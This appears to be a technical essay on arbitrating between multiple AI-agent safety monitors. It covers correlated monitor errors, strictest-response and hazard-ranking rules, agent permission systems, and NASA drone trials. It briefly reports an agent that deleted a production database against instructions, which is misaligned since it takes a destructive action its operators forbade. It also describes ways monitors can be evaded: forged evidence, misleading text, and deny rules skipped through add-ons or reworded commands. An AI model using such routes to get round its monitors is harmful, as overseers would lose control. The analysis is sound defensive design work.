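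To apply the rule, a designer must know each monitor's error rates, how often the hazard occurs and how serious each type of error is, as *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) notes. Most designers don't know all of these. *Adaptive decision fusion for unequiprobable sources* notes that the error rates are not readily available in practice, and estimates them by comparing each monitor's output with the group's decision. That could work well if the group is usually right, but if every monitor misses the same kind of leak, the method would never count those misses as errors.

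Reactor engineers can estimate failure rates from long operating records. For example, *Reliability Study* (Wierman, Beck and colleagues, 2002) used data from 1984 to 1998 on one manufacturer's protection systems. By contrast, developers of AI monitors may replace a classifier within months, and one of Anthropic's published miss rates for auto mode is based on 52 actions.

A monitor that cannot reach a judgment can count as zero in the total if the reason it failed is unrelated to the hazard. An encrypted upload that a monitor cannot read may not meet this condition, because someone stealing data has a reason to encrypt it. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) lists missing reports among the open problems for newer methods that learn how to combine decisions.

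### When monitors fail together

All the calculations so far assume that monitors make independent errors, which is unlikely if they share a model or an input. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact probability that two monitors both miss, where ρ is the correlation between their misses:

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ √[m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂)]

If two monitors each miss 5% of hazards, they both miss 0.25% of hazards when the correlation between their misses, ρ, is zero. When ρ is 0.39, they both miss 2.1%, more than eight times as many. When ρ is 1, they both miss 5%, because the second monitor catches none of the hazards that the first misses.

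Correlation between pairs of monitors can still understate how often all of them fail together. Suppose all three classifiers in the earlier example miss the same 1% of leaks, perhaps because they all read a misleading file description. Each classifier still misses 5% of leaks overall and errs independently on the rest. The correlation between any two is then only about 0.19, but one-of-three voting misses 1% of leaks, about 80 times the 0.0125% expected if all errors were independent. The miss rate for two-of-three voting rises less, from 0.73% to about 1.5%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found the same effect among 67 models answering open-ended mathematics, coding and science questions. Every model was wrong 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as estimates from pairwise correlation predicted.

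Voting also works less well when the classifiers share false alarms. If 1% of harmless actions set off all three classifiers, the false-alarm rate of two-of-three voting rises from 0.12% to about 1%. Fewer than one alert in 100 is then real, down from one in 13.

Nuclear engineers met this problem when software entered protection systems. A report for the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, explains that designers of analog systems could usually assume that a common failure would come from a slow process such as corrosion or wear. Slow processes give inspectors time to find the first bad channel before the others fail. But a programming error can affect every copy at once, when they all receive the input that triggers it.

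In principle, designers can correct the weights for correlation between monitors. *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* extends Chair and Varshney's rule to include the correlations among every pair, triple and larger group of monitors. Nine monitors have 502 such correlations during a hazard and another 502 without one. A few dozen known hazards are too few to estimate them reliably.

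### How closely AI models' errors match

The measured correlations between language models are high. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes:

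effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding more models with the same average correlation, ρ, could never raise the effective number of independent votes above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, where less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the models were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time. The panel scored 72.0%, and its best member alone scored 71.8%.

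Established methods for weighting the judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voting would have achieved, even with access to the correct answers. People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But Kohli also found about two effective votes in a different task, where the judges chose the better of two responses.

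Adding a monitor from another developer provides less independent evidence than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third expected by chance. Models from the same developer agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Upgrading all the monitors could therefore lower each one's miss rate but make the remaining misses more likely to coincide.

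Choosing models for their diversity modestly reduces wrong majority answers. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups chosen this way gave fewer of them than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the rate fell from 9.9 to 9.0 per 100 questions.

These studies test models on questions and judgements rather than as safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around an older open language model, including a guard classifier, a text filter and two probes that read the model's internal activity. They recorded which harmful requests got past each one. For comparison, they ran the same test twice on the model with no safeguard, and the two sets of results correlated at 0.62. The correlation between the results for any two safeguards did not differ measurably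 from that level. Much of the overlap arose because some requests are harder to stop than others, whatever the safeguard.

The 0.62 does not belong in the formula for joint misses, because the formula applies to two monitors that receive the same input, and the testers could reword a request for each safeguard. Testing the whole stack was more informative. Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted from the safeguards' separate results that the stack would refuse 60% of harmless requests in their test set, but it refused 83%. One possible reason is that the safeguards run in sequence and some of them change what the later ones receive. The guard classifier's miss rate also depended heavily on the adversary. One kind of automated adversary succeeded against it 3% of the time and another 19%, so weights based on the first test would have been badly wrong in the second.

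### A bound on false quarantines

Pathak and Jain (2026), in *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, offer a formula for false alarms that depends openly on independence. Their system monitors teams of AI agents, carries out the strictest response that any of its policies requests, and can quarantine an agent by cutting off its tools and network access. If ε is the rate of noise in the monitoring data and δ is the policies' false-alarm rate, then with independent noise

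P(false quarantine) ≤ ε + (1 − ε)δ

The bound is 3.08% when ε is 2% and δ is 1.1%. It held in 84% of 10,000 simulations. Pathak and Jain trace the failures to noise with a correlation above 0.3. They propose multiplying the bound by 1 + ρ, which gives 3.70% when ρ is 0.2. The corrected bound held in 96% of runs with correlated noise, so the correction provides a useful safety margin but doesn't guarantee that the bound will hold.

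The failures probably happened because correlated noise made false quarantines arrive in clusters, so that some runs had many and others few. A company that planned for the average could then lose several healthy agents on the same afternoon. Correlation between the two kinds of error cannot explain the failures by itself, because the chance that at least one error occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities, here 3.1%, however closely they are linked.

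### Counting sources instead of votes

*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on voting among AI monitors. In the paper, an agent proposes to pay an invoice, and 12 monitors check the payment before it goes through. Each monitor combines one of four small language models with one of three sources of evidence: the invoice e-mail, the company's vendor record or the vendor's web portal. A miss means approving a fraudulent payment, and a false alarm means blocking a correct one.

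Forged evidence misled monitors that read the forged source and almost never affected the others, whichever model they used. Monitors that shared a source tended to fail together under attack (rank correlation 0.70), while sharing a model family had almost no correlation with failing together (0.01). This is consistent with the findings of Kim and colleagues, whose models all read the same questions, so only differences between the models could make their errors differ.

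Zanolini therefore tested a rule that approves a payment only if the approving monitors read at least two different sources. It blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best vote-counting rule, which weighted each monitor's vote by its accuracy, and 57% for a simple majority rule. The source rule and the weighted vote both let through about 0.1% of frauds. Many of the test payments came with text designed to make monitors reject them, and this text worked on several of the small models at once, whatever source they read. The vote-counting rules then received too few approvals, while the source rule needed only two from different sources.

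The more capable models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, ignored nearly all the misleading text, but each still approved a fraud when its only source contained forged payment details. Any monitor with nothing else to check would do the same, so three capable monitors that read the same forged invoice would all approve the payment.

The source rule failed in one case. A single misleading text caused 10 of the 12 monitors to reject correct payments, and the two that still approved both read the invoice. With only those 12 monitors, any rule that accepted these two approvals would also accept a fraud backed by a forged invoice. Zanolini added a 13th monitor, an ordinary program that compares the payment with the vendor record and is not affected by misleading text. With it, the source rule could handle every attack in the study, and it blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared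 with 5.8% for the best counting rule.

In the database example, a useful second monitor for leaks would look up who owns the destination account in the cloud provider's records. This is possible only when an independent record exists, and Zanolini limits the findings to actions that have one. Even when such records exist, designers rarely divide them among monitors. In nearly all the published designs Zanolini reviewed, every monitor sees the agent's whole history of actions and tool results, so one misleading document can reach all of them.

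## Letting the strictest response win

Voting can help an arbiter decide whether a hazard is real. If several hazards are real, the arbiter still has to choose a response. The simplest method is to carry out the most cautious response that any monitor recommends:

1. Before deployment, the designer ranks all the possible responses from least to most cautious.
2. When alerts arrive, the arbiter lists the response that each monitor recommends. A silent monitor counts as "continue".
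3. The arbiter carries out the highest-ranked response on the list.

For the database example, a designer might choose this ranking:

continue < log < ask a person < block the command < hand over to the backup < stop the agent

The four monitors recommend blocking, asking, stopping and handing over. The arbiter ranks stopping as the strictest response, so it stops the agent, and the database is lost at midnight. If the designer had ranked handing over above stopping, the backup script would have copied the data to the spare disk. Either ranking might well pass a design review, including the one that loses the data, because stopping sounds like the safest action.

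### Why the result is unique and never weakens

Pathak and Jain prove two useful properties of the rule. Number the responses by rank, and write r₁ to rₙ for the ones that n monitors recommend. The arbiter's response is

R = max(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

A finite list of ranks has exactly one highest value, so the arbiter finds the same result regardless of the order in which the monitors run. This helps in software, where a text filter may finish long before a language-model classifier, although the arbiter still has to wait for the slower one.

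Adding a monitor also never makes the response less cautious, because max(R, rₙ₊₁) is at least R. A company can install a second vendor's monitor without worrying that it will cancel an alert from the first vendor's.

The proof of uniqueness assumes that each policy always gives the same output for the same event, which may not be true of a language-model classifier. The maximum is still unique for any one set of outputs, but the same command could pass on one run and fail on the next.

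The proofs work for any complete ranking, including a bad one. Pathak and Jain use two conflicting rankings. Their formal definitions rank denying an action above quarantining the agent, while their enforcement levels put quarantine at the top. If one policy recommends denying a message and another recommends quarantining the agent that sent it, the formal ranking would deny the message and leave the agent connected, but the enforcement levels would quarantine the agent.

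Their treatment of confidence is also questionable. Each policy reports a response and a confidence between 0 and 1, and the combined result takes the strictest response and the highest confidence separately. If one policy allows an action with confidence 0.99 and another denies it with confidence 0.50, the result is a denial with confidence 0.99, even though that figure came from the policy that allowed the action. An arbiter that passes a confidence on to an operator should use the one reported with the winning response.

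### Deny, ask and allow

Access-control software faced the same choice long before AI agents existed. XACML, a standard language for access rules from the standards body OASIS, offers several ways to combine rules that disagree:

- Deny-overrides refuses a request if any applicable rule denies it.
- Permit-overrides grants a request if any applicable rule permits it.
- First-applicable goes through the rules in their listed order and follows the first one that applies.

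Suppose one rule lets all staff read a file and another bars anyone who is on leave. When an employee on leave tries to read the file, deny-overrides denies access and permit-overrides allows it. First-applicable follows whichever rule is listed first, so swapping the two rules changes the result.

Deny-overrides is the strictest-response rule applied to just two responses, permit and deny. Under permit-overrides, any permit wins, so a new rule can loosen the outcome but never tighten it. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes how two newer policy engines settle conflicts. In Cedar, Amazon's policy language, a prohibition always overrides a permission. In Open Policy Agent, the outcome depends on the order in which the engine loads its bundles of rules.

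Software for AI agents has mostly adopted deny-overrides and added a middle response, asking a person. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, propose a common layer of rules for all the agents in a company. This layer ranks "deny" above "approve" above "allow". "Approve" suspends the action until a person agrees to it. The system evaluates every matching rule and refuses any action that no rule matches.

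That default creates an exception to the guarantee about added monitors. The system refuses any action that no rule covers, so adding a single "allow" rule for that action turns the refusal into a permission. The paper also gives two versions of its ranking. The first applies the ranking to all matching rules. The second compares the rules' priority numbers first and uses the ranking only to break ties, so a high-priority permission can override a low-priority prohibition. A company that wants the strictest response to win needs the first version.

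Claude Code uses the simpler version. According to Anthropic's permission documentation, the program checks its "deny" rules first, then "ask", then "allow", and applies the first rule that matches, regardless of which rule is more specific. For example, a rule that denies every command for Amazon's cloud service also blocks the command that lists stored files, even if another rule allows exactly that command.

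The program applies similar logic to the parts of an action. A command that chains several others runs without a question only if the program can clear every part, and one denied part blocks the whole chain. When a file path is a link to another file, a "deny" rule applies if either the link or its target matches, but an "allow" rule applies only if both match.

Customers can add their own checks, called hooks, which can block an action but cannot override a "deny" or "ask" rule by approving one. "Deny" rules hold even in the mode that skips permission prompts, according to Anthropic's developer guide. However, another kind of add-on, a "mod", can approve an action that a "deny" rule refuses if the computer has no company-managed settings and the user has not logged in through a team or enterprise account. Whether a "deny" rule holds therefore depends on who can install add-ons.

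Other products rank responses differently. OpenAI's rules for its programming agent Codex put "forbidden" above "prompt" above "allow". Docker's agent checks "deny", then "allow", then "ask". Claude Code also has a sandbox, which uses the operating system to restrict what commands can read and write. The University of Vermont warns in its user guide that permission to read a location overrides a prohibition in this sandbox. The table shows what happens when two rules match the same action.

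| Set of rules | "Allow" and "deny" both match | "Allow" and "ask" both match |
|---|---|---|
| UPA, at equal priority | Refuses | Asks |
| Claude Code permissions | Refuses | Asks |
| Codex | Refuses | Asks |
| Docker's agent | Refuses | Goes ahead |
| Claude Code sandbox, reading files | Goes ahead | No "ask" setting |

These differences could surprise users. Suppose a programmer allows all commands for the version-control program Git but wants to be asked before each upload of code. Claude Code would ask, but Docker's agent would upload without asking, because it ranks the general permission above the rule to ask first.

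A ranking settles conflicts only among the rules it covers. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) finds that tools for enforcing policies on AI applications usually handle one policy at a time, although companies need to enforce several at once. If two separate products can each refuse a command, one refusal is enough to block it, so the strictest response wins even though nobody chose that rule. But if one product responds by stopping the agent and the other by handing over to a backup, no rule ranks the two responses.

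The strictest response can lose even within one product, as when a permission rule in Claude Code lets an action skip the classifier. A strict rule has no effect if it fails to match. Anthropic notes that a rule against the usual form of Git's push command does not stop the same command written with an extra option. An instruction in a prompt is not a monitor. Baracaldo describes an agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions not to change anything, and blames the use of a prompt where the company needed enforced access control.

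### Landing over hovering in NASA's drone trials

NASA flight-tested the strictest-response rule on an eight-motor drone with an ordinary commercial autopilot. In *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, Ancel, Moore and colleagues describe an independent onboard computer that monitored several hazards and could change the autopilot's flight mode. Its arbiter ranked immediate landing above landing at an assigned place, and both above hovering.

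| Hazard | Condition for an alert | Recommended response | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation loss | Satellite positioning reaches a failure level | Land immediately | 1 |
| Low battery | Less than 200 seconds of flight remain | Land immediately | 1 |
| Lost radio link | The pilot's control signal falls below a minimum | Land at an assigned place | 2 |
| Nearby obstacle | The drone is within 50 feet of a building or tree | Hover | 3 |
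| Loss of control | Depends on its likelihood and the expected harm to people below | Land immediately, land at an assigned place, or continue | 1, 2 or none |

The loss-of-control monitor estimated where the drone would hit the ground if it failed. It then calculated the probability of casualties from the number of people there, the shelter they had and the energy of the impact. To avoid damaging real equipment, the team gave the system a constant strong wind as input, which kept its rating for loss of control at "probable" or higher throughout. The monitor's recommendation therefore depended only on the people below.

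On 61 flights between August 2021 and July 2022, the computer only logged the responses it would have chosen. On another 54 flights, up to October 2023, it sent its commands to the autopilot. On flight 097, which Ancel and colleagues describe in detail, the drone came too close to a building at the first two test points and hovered, with no competing recommendation.

At point 3 the drone approached a dense crowd. The expected harm exceeded the limit, so the loss-of-control monitor recommended landing at the assigned place. The drone was also too close to a building, so the proximity monitor recommended hovering. The arbiter commanded the landing instead of the hover, as it did in a similar case on flight 115. The pilot then disconnected the research computer from the autopilot and flew on.

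About half a minute later, at point 4, the drone was in a narrow corridor between two buildings with a dense crowd below. The expected harm was now even higher, so one monitor recommended an immediate landing while the other still recommended hovering. When the pilot reconnected the computer, the arbiter commanded the landing and the drone began to descend. The pilot took back control within seconds.

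The arbiter followed its ranking correctly both times, but the results are troubling. At point 3, flying to the assigned place meant leaving a spot where the proximity monitor had flagged further movement as risky. At point 4, the system recommended landing because so many people were below, but landing would have brought the drone down among them.

The drone could have flown away from the crowd, because its motors and autopilot were healthy. The high likelihood of failure on this flight came from the wind setting. Landing would have been easier to justify if the drone had been about to fail, since a controlled descent should do less damage than a fall.

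The flights took place over an empty test range, with buildings and crowds that existed only in software. Virtual obstacles are enough to check that a monitor raises its alert at the right distance, that the arbiter selects the response its ranking requires, and that the autopilot changes mode. They cannot show whether the chosen response would have reduced injuries, and the team did not try to evaluate how the autopilot flew after each change of mode. Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that the virtual range gave good verification results but not full validation. The trials are therefore strong evidence that an arbiter can apply a ranking in flight, but they provide almost none that this ranking is the right one.

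### When the stricter response does more harm

The case for letting the strictest response win depends on three assumptions: all responses can be ranked by how cautious they are, a stricter response never does more harm than a milder one, and false alarms do little harm. Each assumption holds in only some systems.

Even NASA's three manoeuvres are hard to rank in a single order, because the most cautious response depends on the hazard. If the battery is failing, landing at once is safer than hovering, which uses up the remaining charge. A healthy drone over a crowd should fly elsewhere before it lands. Beside a building, it may be safest to hover until the pilot takes over.

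The assumption about harm can be written exactly. Let H(r, s) be the harm that follows from response r in situation s. The strictest-response rule is safe in general only if

H(r′, s) ≤ H(r, s) for every situation s, whenever r′ ranks above r

Access control usually comes close to meeting this condition. If a program refuses to open a file, the file stays as it was and the user can ask again. A drone in the air and an agent with a deadline have no such neutral state. Landing the drone over the crowd breaks the condition, and so does stopping the agent 20 minutes before the database disappears.

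An urgent repair is another counterexample. Suppose thieves are copying 1,000 customer records a minute from a web shop, and an agent has written a patch that would shut them out. The patch changes files the agent has never touched, so an anomaly detector recommends blocking it. If the arbiter blocks the patch and a person takes half an hour to approve it, the thieves copy another 30,000 records. A bad patch might have taken the website down, but the shop could have restored the old version from a backup.

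Adding a monitor for stolen records would not solve this problem. It would recommend installing the patch, which the arbiter treats as "continue", the lowest rank. The arbiter always follows a recommendation to wait over one to go ahead, however much harm the delay does.

False alarms also accumulate. Since one monitor is enough to trigger a response, the rule has the false-alarm rate of a one-out-of-n vote. Pathak and Jain run 25 policies. If each gave a false alarm on 1% of harmless actions, independently of the others, the share of harmless actions with at least one false alarm would be

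1 − 0.99²⁵ ≈ 22%

Pathak and Jain report a total false-alarm rate of 1.1% for their full system in one comparison. Keeping the total at that rate would allow each policy only about one false alarm per 2,300 harmless actions. Adding monitors never weakens enforcement, but each new one must be very accurate for the system to remain usable.

The rule also gives every monitor a veto, which an attacker can exploit. Zanolini's misleading texts made several small models reject correct payments. Under the strictest-response rule, an attacker would need to fool only one of them to stop a payment.

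### Graduated responses

Designers can reduce the harm from false alarms by adding milder responses. Pathak and Jain use five levels: allow, alert, flag, redirect and quarantine. When they replaced these with just allow and deny, the false-positive rate rose from 1.1% to 8.9% of legitimate operations.

The increase surprised them, because they had expected the number of levels to make no difference. They trace it to borderline cases, where a policy's confidence was between 0.48 and 0.52. The system could respond mildly to these cases when it had five levels, but had to deny the action when it had only two.

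That explanation suggests that some false alarms became milder instead of disappearing. An operation that gets a harmless flag may not count as a false positive, even though somebody might still have to read it. This is an improvement if the flag takes a few seconds to read and a denial would have held up an order. The result comes from a prototype with five agents and artificial violations, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

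Separate thresholds for different kinds of operation seem to help about as much. Early versions of the prototype used the same confidence threshold for everything and had a false-positive rate above 6%. When Pathak and Jain set one threshold for operations on European citizens' personal data and others for less sensitive work, the rate fell to 0.9%. A designer can therefore keep the strictest-response rule and still decide how much evidence a monitor needs to trigger a strict response for each type of action.

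Graduated systems often become stricter with repeated violations, which can bring the false alarms back. Pathak and Jain compute the level as

level = min(4, base + ⌊violations / k⌋)

Here, "base" is the level for the current violation, "violations" is how many the agent has accumulated within a fixed period, and k is how many it takes to move up one level. The brackets mean rounding down, and level 4 is quarantine.

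Suppose k is 2 and an honest agent performs 1,000 harmless actions within the period. At a false-positive rate of 1.1%, it collects about 11 false violations. Even if the latest violation warrants only an alert (level 1), the formula gives min(4, 1 + 5) = 4, and the system quarantines the agent. Counting violations penalises busy agents, so a designer should probably use the share of an agent's actions that raise alerts instead, or leave the mildest alerts out of the count.

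### Exceptions that outrank a prohibition

Sometimes a company wants a permission to override a prohibition. In Claude Code, an "allow" rule can't override a "deny" rule, so an administrator has to narrow the "deny" rule. Joshi and colleagues instead use a higher rule, which they call a meta-policy, to set which of two particular rules takes precedence.

In one of their examples, which resembles the database upload, a company prohibits all exports of regulated data. A separate permission lets an agent export the data if it presents a credential from the compliance office, and a meta-policy ranks that permission above the prohibition. An agent with no credential, or with one from an issuer the policy does not name, still cannot export the data.

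In another example, a payment agent is not allowed to make a high-value payment alone, but approval from the treasury overrides the prohibition. The permission also creates a duty to report the payment to the authorities, which a second meta-policy waives for legally exempt customers. A designer could not express a duty that arises from a permission with only "allow" and "deny".

This approach deliberately gives up the guarantee that a new rule never weakens enforcement. In return, each exception names the rule it overrides and the authority behind it, and the system records which rule decided the case. Joshi and colleagues hope this will prevent "authority creep", in which staff gradually raise an agent's spending limit or drop its confirmation steps until nobody remembers deciding to trust it so much. If the limit is a rule, raising it requires a visible change to that rule.

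The only evidence so far comes from a prototype, which answers a query in under ten milliseconds but only simulates checking credentials. The paper does not measure how often exceptions lead to better decisions. An exception also has to exist before the emergency. In the database example, it would help only if somebody had authorised the storage account and ranked that authorisation above the data-leak alert before 11:40 p.m.

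### Checking rules for overlaps in advance

A designer can also try to remove conflicts before the arbiter ever meets them. Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *VEPA*, do this for a set of rules that grows while an agent is in use. Each rule has a condition and a decision, either "allow" or "refuse". The scope of a rule is the set of all events that meet its condition. Two rules r and r′ conflict if their decisions differ and

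Scope(r) ∩ Scope(r′) ≠ ∅

so at least one possible event falls under both. For example, one rule might refuse to send confidential data to anyone outside the company, while another allows any transfer that a manager has authorised. They conflict over an authorised transfer of confidential data to an outsider. Nobody has to wait for such a transfer to happen, because every event is a record with fixed fields, such as the sensitivity of the data and the recipient's affiliation, and each field has a limited list of values. A program can check whether any combination satisfies both conditions.

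In VEPA, a language model proposes new rules after the system makes mistakes, and an ordinary program rejects any set that contains two conflicting rules. The program returns an event that falls under both rules so the model can narrow one of them. Once no rules conflict, it no longer matters whether "refuse" outranks "allow", because no event gets both.

A new rule takes effect only after enough past cases support it. Nguyen and colleagues estimate a range for the rule's error rate from the past cases it would have decided correctly and incorrectly, then compare the top of that range with a limit. If the estimate starts by treating all error rates as equally likely and the designer wants 95% confidence, the top of the range is still 13% after 20 correct cases with no errors. Getting it below 5% would take 58 correct cases with no errors. The same test could be used to decide when to let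 a new monitor overrule all the others.

In tests on a mixture of three sets of safety and security cases, removing the program that rejects faulty rules lowered the final F1 score by 0.13, from about 0.86 for the full system. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both missed hazards and false alarms. The program rejects badly formed rules as well as conflicting ones, so conflicts may not account for the whole drop. In a separate test, letting new rules take effect without supporting cases lowered the score by 0.03.

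These guarantees apply only after a language model has turned the agent's action into a record. If the model labels a confidential file as public, the rules will apply consistently to the wrong facts. The method also needs access to all the rules, which a company may not have if it buys its monitors from several vendors.

Classifiers are harder to check because their conditions have no exact boundary. *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in software that sends each question to a suitable language model. One classifier detects mathematics and another detects science, and each raises a signal when its score exceeds 0.5. A question about quantum tunnelling scores 0.52 for mathematics and 0.89 for science, so both signals are active. The software chooses the mathematics model, despite its much lower score, because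 the mathematics rule has higher priority. A safety arbiter with a fixed ranking can make the same mistake when a doubtful alert triggers the stricter response.

Whether such an overlap can be found in advance depends on the type of classifier. Some compare a text with a typical example of each category by representing both as directions in space and measuring the angle between them. If the thresholds are τ₁ and τ₂, two categories can both be active when the angle between their typical examples is less than

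arccos τ₁ + arccos τ₂

With both thresholds at 0.8, that limit is about 74 degrees. For neural network classifiers that output only a score, Liu and colleagues conclude that nobody can rule out overlaps without knowing what inputs the system will receive.

Their remedy is to make the categories compete. The software converts the scores into shares that add up to one, using the softmax formula:

shareᵢ = exp(scoreᵢ / T) / Σ exp(scoreⱼ / T)

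A low temperature, T, exaggerates the differences between the scores. With T at 0.1 and a third category scoring 0.31, science gets a share of about 0.97 and mathematics 0.02. (The paper gives 0.72 and 0.24, but the formula does not produce those figures.) Only science exceeds 0.5, so no conflict remains.

A threshold of at least one half always prevents overlaps between categories, because two shares cannot both exceed a half if the total is one. Liu and colleagues state that any threshold above 1/k prevents overlaps among k categories, but that is true only as the temperature approaches zero. At an ordinary temperature, three categories could have shares of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and two of them would exceed one third.

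Competition between scores makes sense for categories that exclude each other, such as "customer records" and "invented test data" as labels for a single entry, but it would be dangerous for hazards that can occur together. If a data-leak monitor scored 0.9 and a spending monitor 0.8, the same formula would give them shares of 0.73 and 0.27. The spending alert would disappear because the leak scored slightly higher, even though the upload could easily both leak data and overspend.

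## Ranking hazards by what they could cost

Unlike the strictest-response rule, which compares the responses that monitors recommend, a hazard ranking compares the harms they warn about. The arbiter responds to the worst hazard first, however bold the response is, and then to the next one if there is time.

The two rules can lead to different responses to the same alerts. Suppose the company in the database example adds a monitor that recommends copying the data before midnight. The company ranks a leak of customer data as the worst hazard, permanent loss of the database second and overspending third. At 11:40 p.m. the monitors for all three raise alerts. Under the strictest-response rule, the system stops the agent until tomorrow, and the database is lost. Under the hazard ranking, the system blocks the upload and then runs the backup script. Blocking the upload also takes care of the spending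 alert, because the upload was the expense that triggered it.

A hazard ranking would also help the web shop whose customer records thieves were copying. A theft in progress ranks above an unusual change to files, so the arbiter would install the patch at once.

In exchange, the company gives up the guarantee that a new monitor never makes the response less cautious. After the company adds a theft monitor, the arbiter may install a patch it would previously have blocked. An attacker could exploit this by faking signs of a theft so that the arbiter installs malicious code.

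### NASA's "moral compass"

NASA built a hazard ranking into EVAA, its Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture for aircraft. Mark Skoog, who led the work, explains in Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021) that each EVAA monitor covers one hazard, such as the ground or other aircraft, because a single monitor covering all hazards would be as hard to certify as the artificial intelligence it monitored.

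Separate monitors can request opposite manoeuvres. In Skoog's example, one monitor wants to turn away from another aircraft, towards some rocks, while the ground monitor wants to turn away from the rocks, towards the aircraft. EVAA resolves the conflict in four steps:

1. A monitor detects that the vehicle is about to cross a safety boundary and selects a manoeuvre to prevent it.
2. The monitor uses a set of "rules of behavior" to calculate the consequence if it does not get control.
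3. A component called the moral compass compares the consequences from all the monitors and gives control to the monitor with the highest one.
4. The autopilot flies that monitor's manoeuvre. Once the danger has passed, control returns to the pilot or the mission software.

NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software* ranks human safety above property, and property above the mission. Skoog, in *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, labels a collision in the air "loss of life", a collision with the ground "loss of property", and coming too close to other traffic only "behavioral". In the example with the rocks, the compass would therefore prioritize avoiding the other aircraft, even if the drone then hit the rocks. NASA confirms that EVAA may sacrifice the drone to avoid a piloted aircraft.

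The labels suit a vehicle with nobody on board. In a piloted aircraft, hitting the ground would also kill people, so both monitors would report loss of life and the compass would need a finer scale.

Choosing the highest consequence makes sense under certain conditions. Write h₁ to hₙ for the harms that n hazards would cause, and suppose that manoeuvre i prevents only hazard i. The harm that remains is

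(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) − hᵢ

which is smallest when hᵢ is largest. This assumes that every hazard will certainly happen if nobody prevents it, that each manoeuvre works, and that no manoeuvre affects any other hazard. If three hazards would cause harms of 10, 7 and 6, and a climb would prevent both of the smaller ones, the climb leaves a harm of 10. The compass would instead respond to the largest hazard and leave a harm of 13.

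The calculation also leaves out likelihood. In Hook and Skoog's *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, the collision monitors send the compass a type of manoeuvre and a consequence, but no separate probability. The compass can therefore account for probability only if a monitor includes it in the consequence. A later NASA article describes the compass as "weighing the odds of safety", but Skoog's explanation in Aviation Week mentions only consequences.

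### What EVAA has shown in flight

Flight tests of EVAA began in May 2017. Skoog illustrates one with a no-fly zone and a 600-foot obstacle, in which control passed between the software following the route, the monitor for the airspace boundary and the monitor for ground collisions. The test shows that an arbiter can pass control among monitors in flight, but it is little evidence of how often the ranking gives a good result.

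The pandemic then stopped the next round of flights, and the team moved to simulators. *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021) reports that EVAA resolved priority conflicts between simultaneous hazards in simulation. According to NASA, EVAA avoided mid-air collisions at a rate well above the standards then being considered for small drones.

EVAA flew again between March 2022 and October 2023 on two Sikorsky helicopters. *Integration of Automated Systems Test Campaign NC-IAS* (Baccheschi, Eng and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the software that connected several research programs to the aircraft. Only one of those programs was active at a time, so the campaign did not test arbitration.

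Skoog has since taken the approach to industry by collaborating with the defence company Shield AI. Logan (2025), in *Resilient Shield*, reports a flight in November 2025 that combined a ground-collision monitor with one that keeps a safe distance from traffic. With traffic on its right and terrain also in the way, the aircraft avoided both by turning left and climbing, so the system did not have to accept one harm to prevent another. None of these accounts describes a flight in which it had to, although the moral compass exists for that situation. Shield AI planned to offer the software to customers by mid-2026.

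### Lexicographic order and rulebooks

The order of life, property and mission is an example of a lexicographic order, which works like the order of words in a dictionary. Write the harm from each option as a list, with the most important kind first:

a = (lives lost, property lost, mission lost)

Option a is better than option b if it has the smaller number in the first position where their lists differ. The arbiter compares deaths first, so no amount of property damage can outweigh a single death. It compares property damage only if both options would cause the same number of deaths, and harm to the mission only if property damage is equal too.

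A lexicographic order forces the designer to rank every pair of harms. Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed a looser structure for automated driving in 2019, called a rulebook. Each rule r assigns a number r(x) to a possible course of action x, which measures how badly x violates the rule. The designer states which rules outrank others but can leave some pairs unranked. Course x is at least as good as course y if

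for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

In other words, x may do worse on a rule only if it does better on a more important one.

Suppose the company decides that leaking records and losing them are both worse than overspending, but cannot decide which of the two is worse. These are invented figures for three plans:

| Plan | Records leaked | Records lost | Dollars over the limit |
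|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out the upload | 50,000 | 0 | 40 |
| Stop the agent | 0 | 50,000 | 0 |
| Run the backup script | 0 | 0 | 10 |

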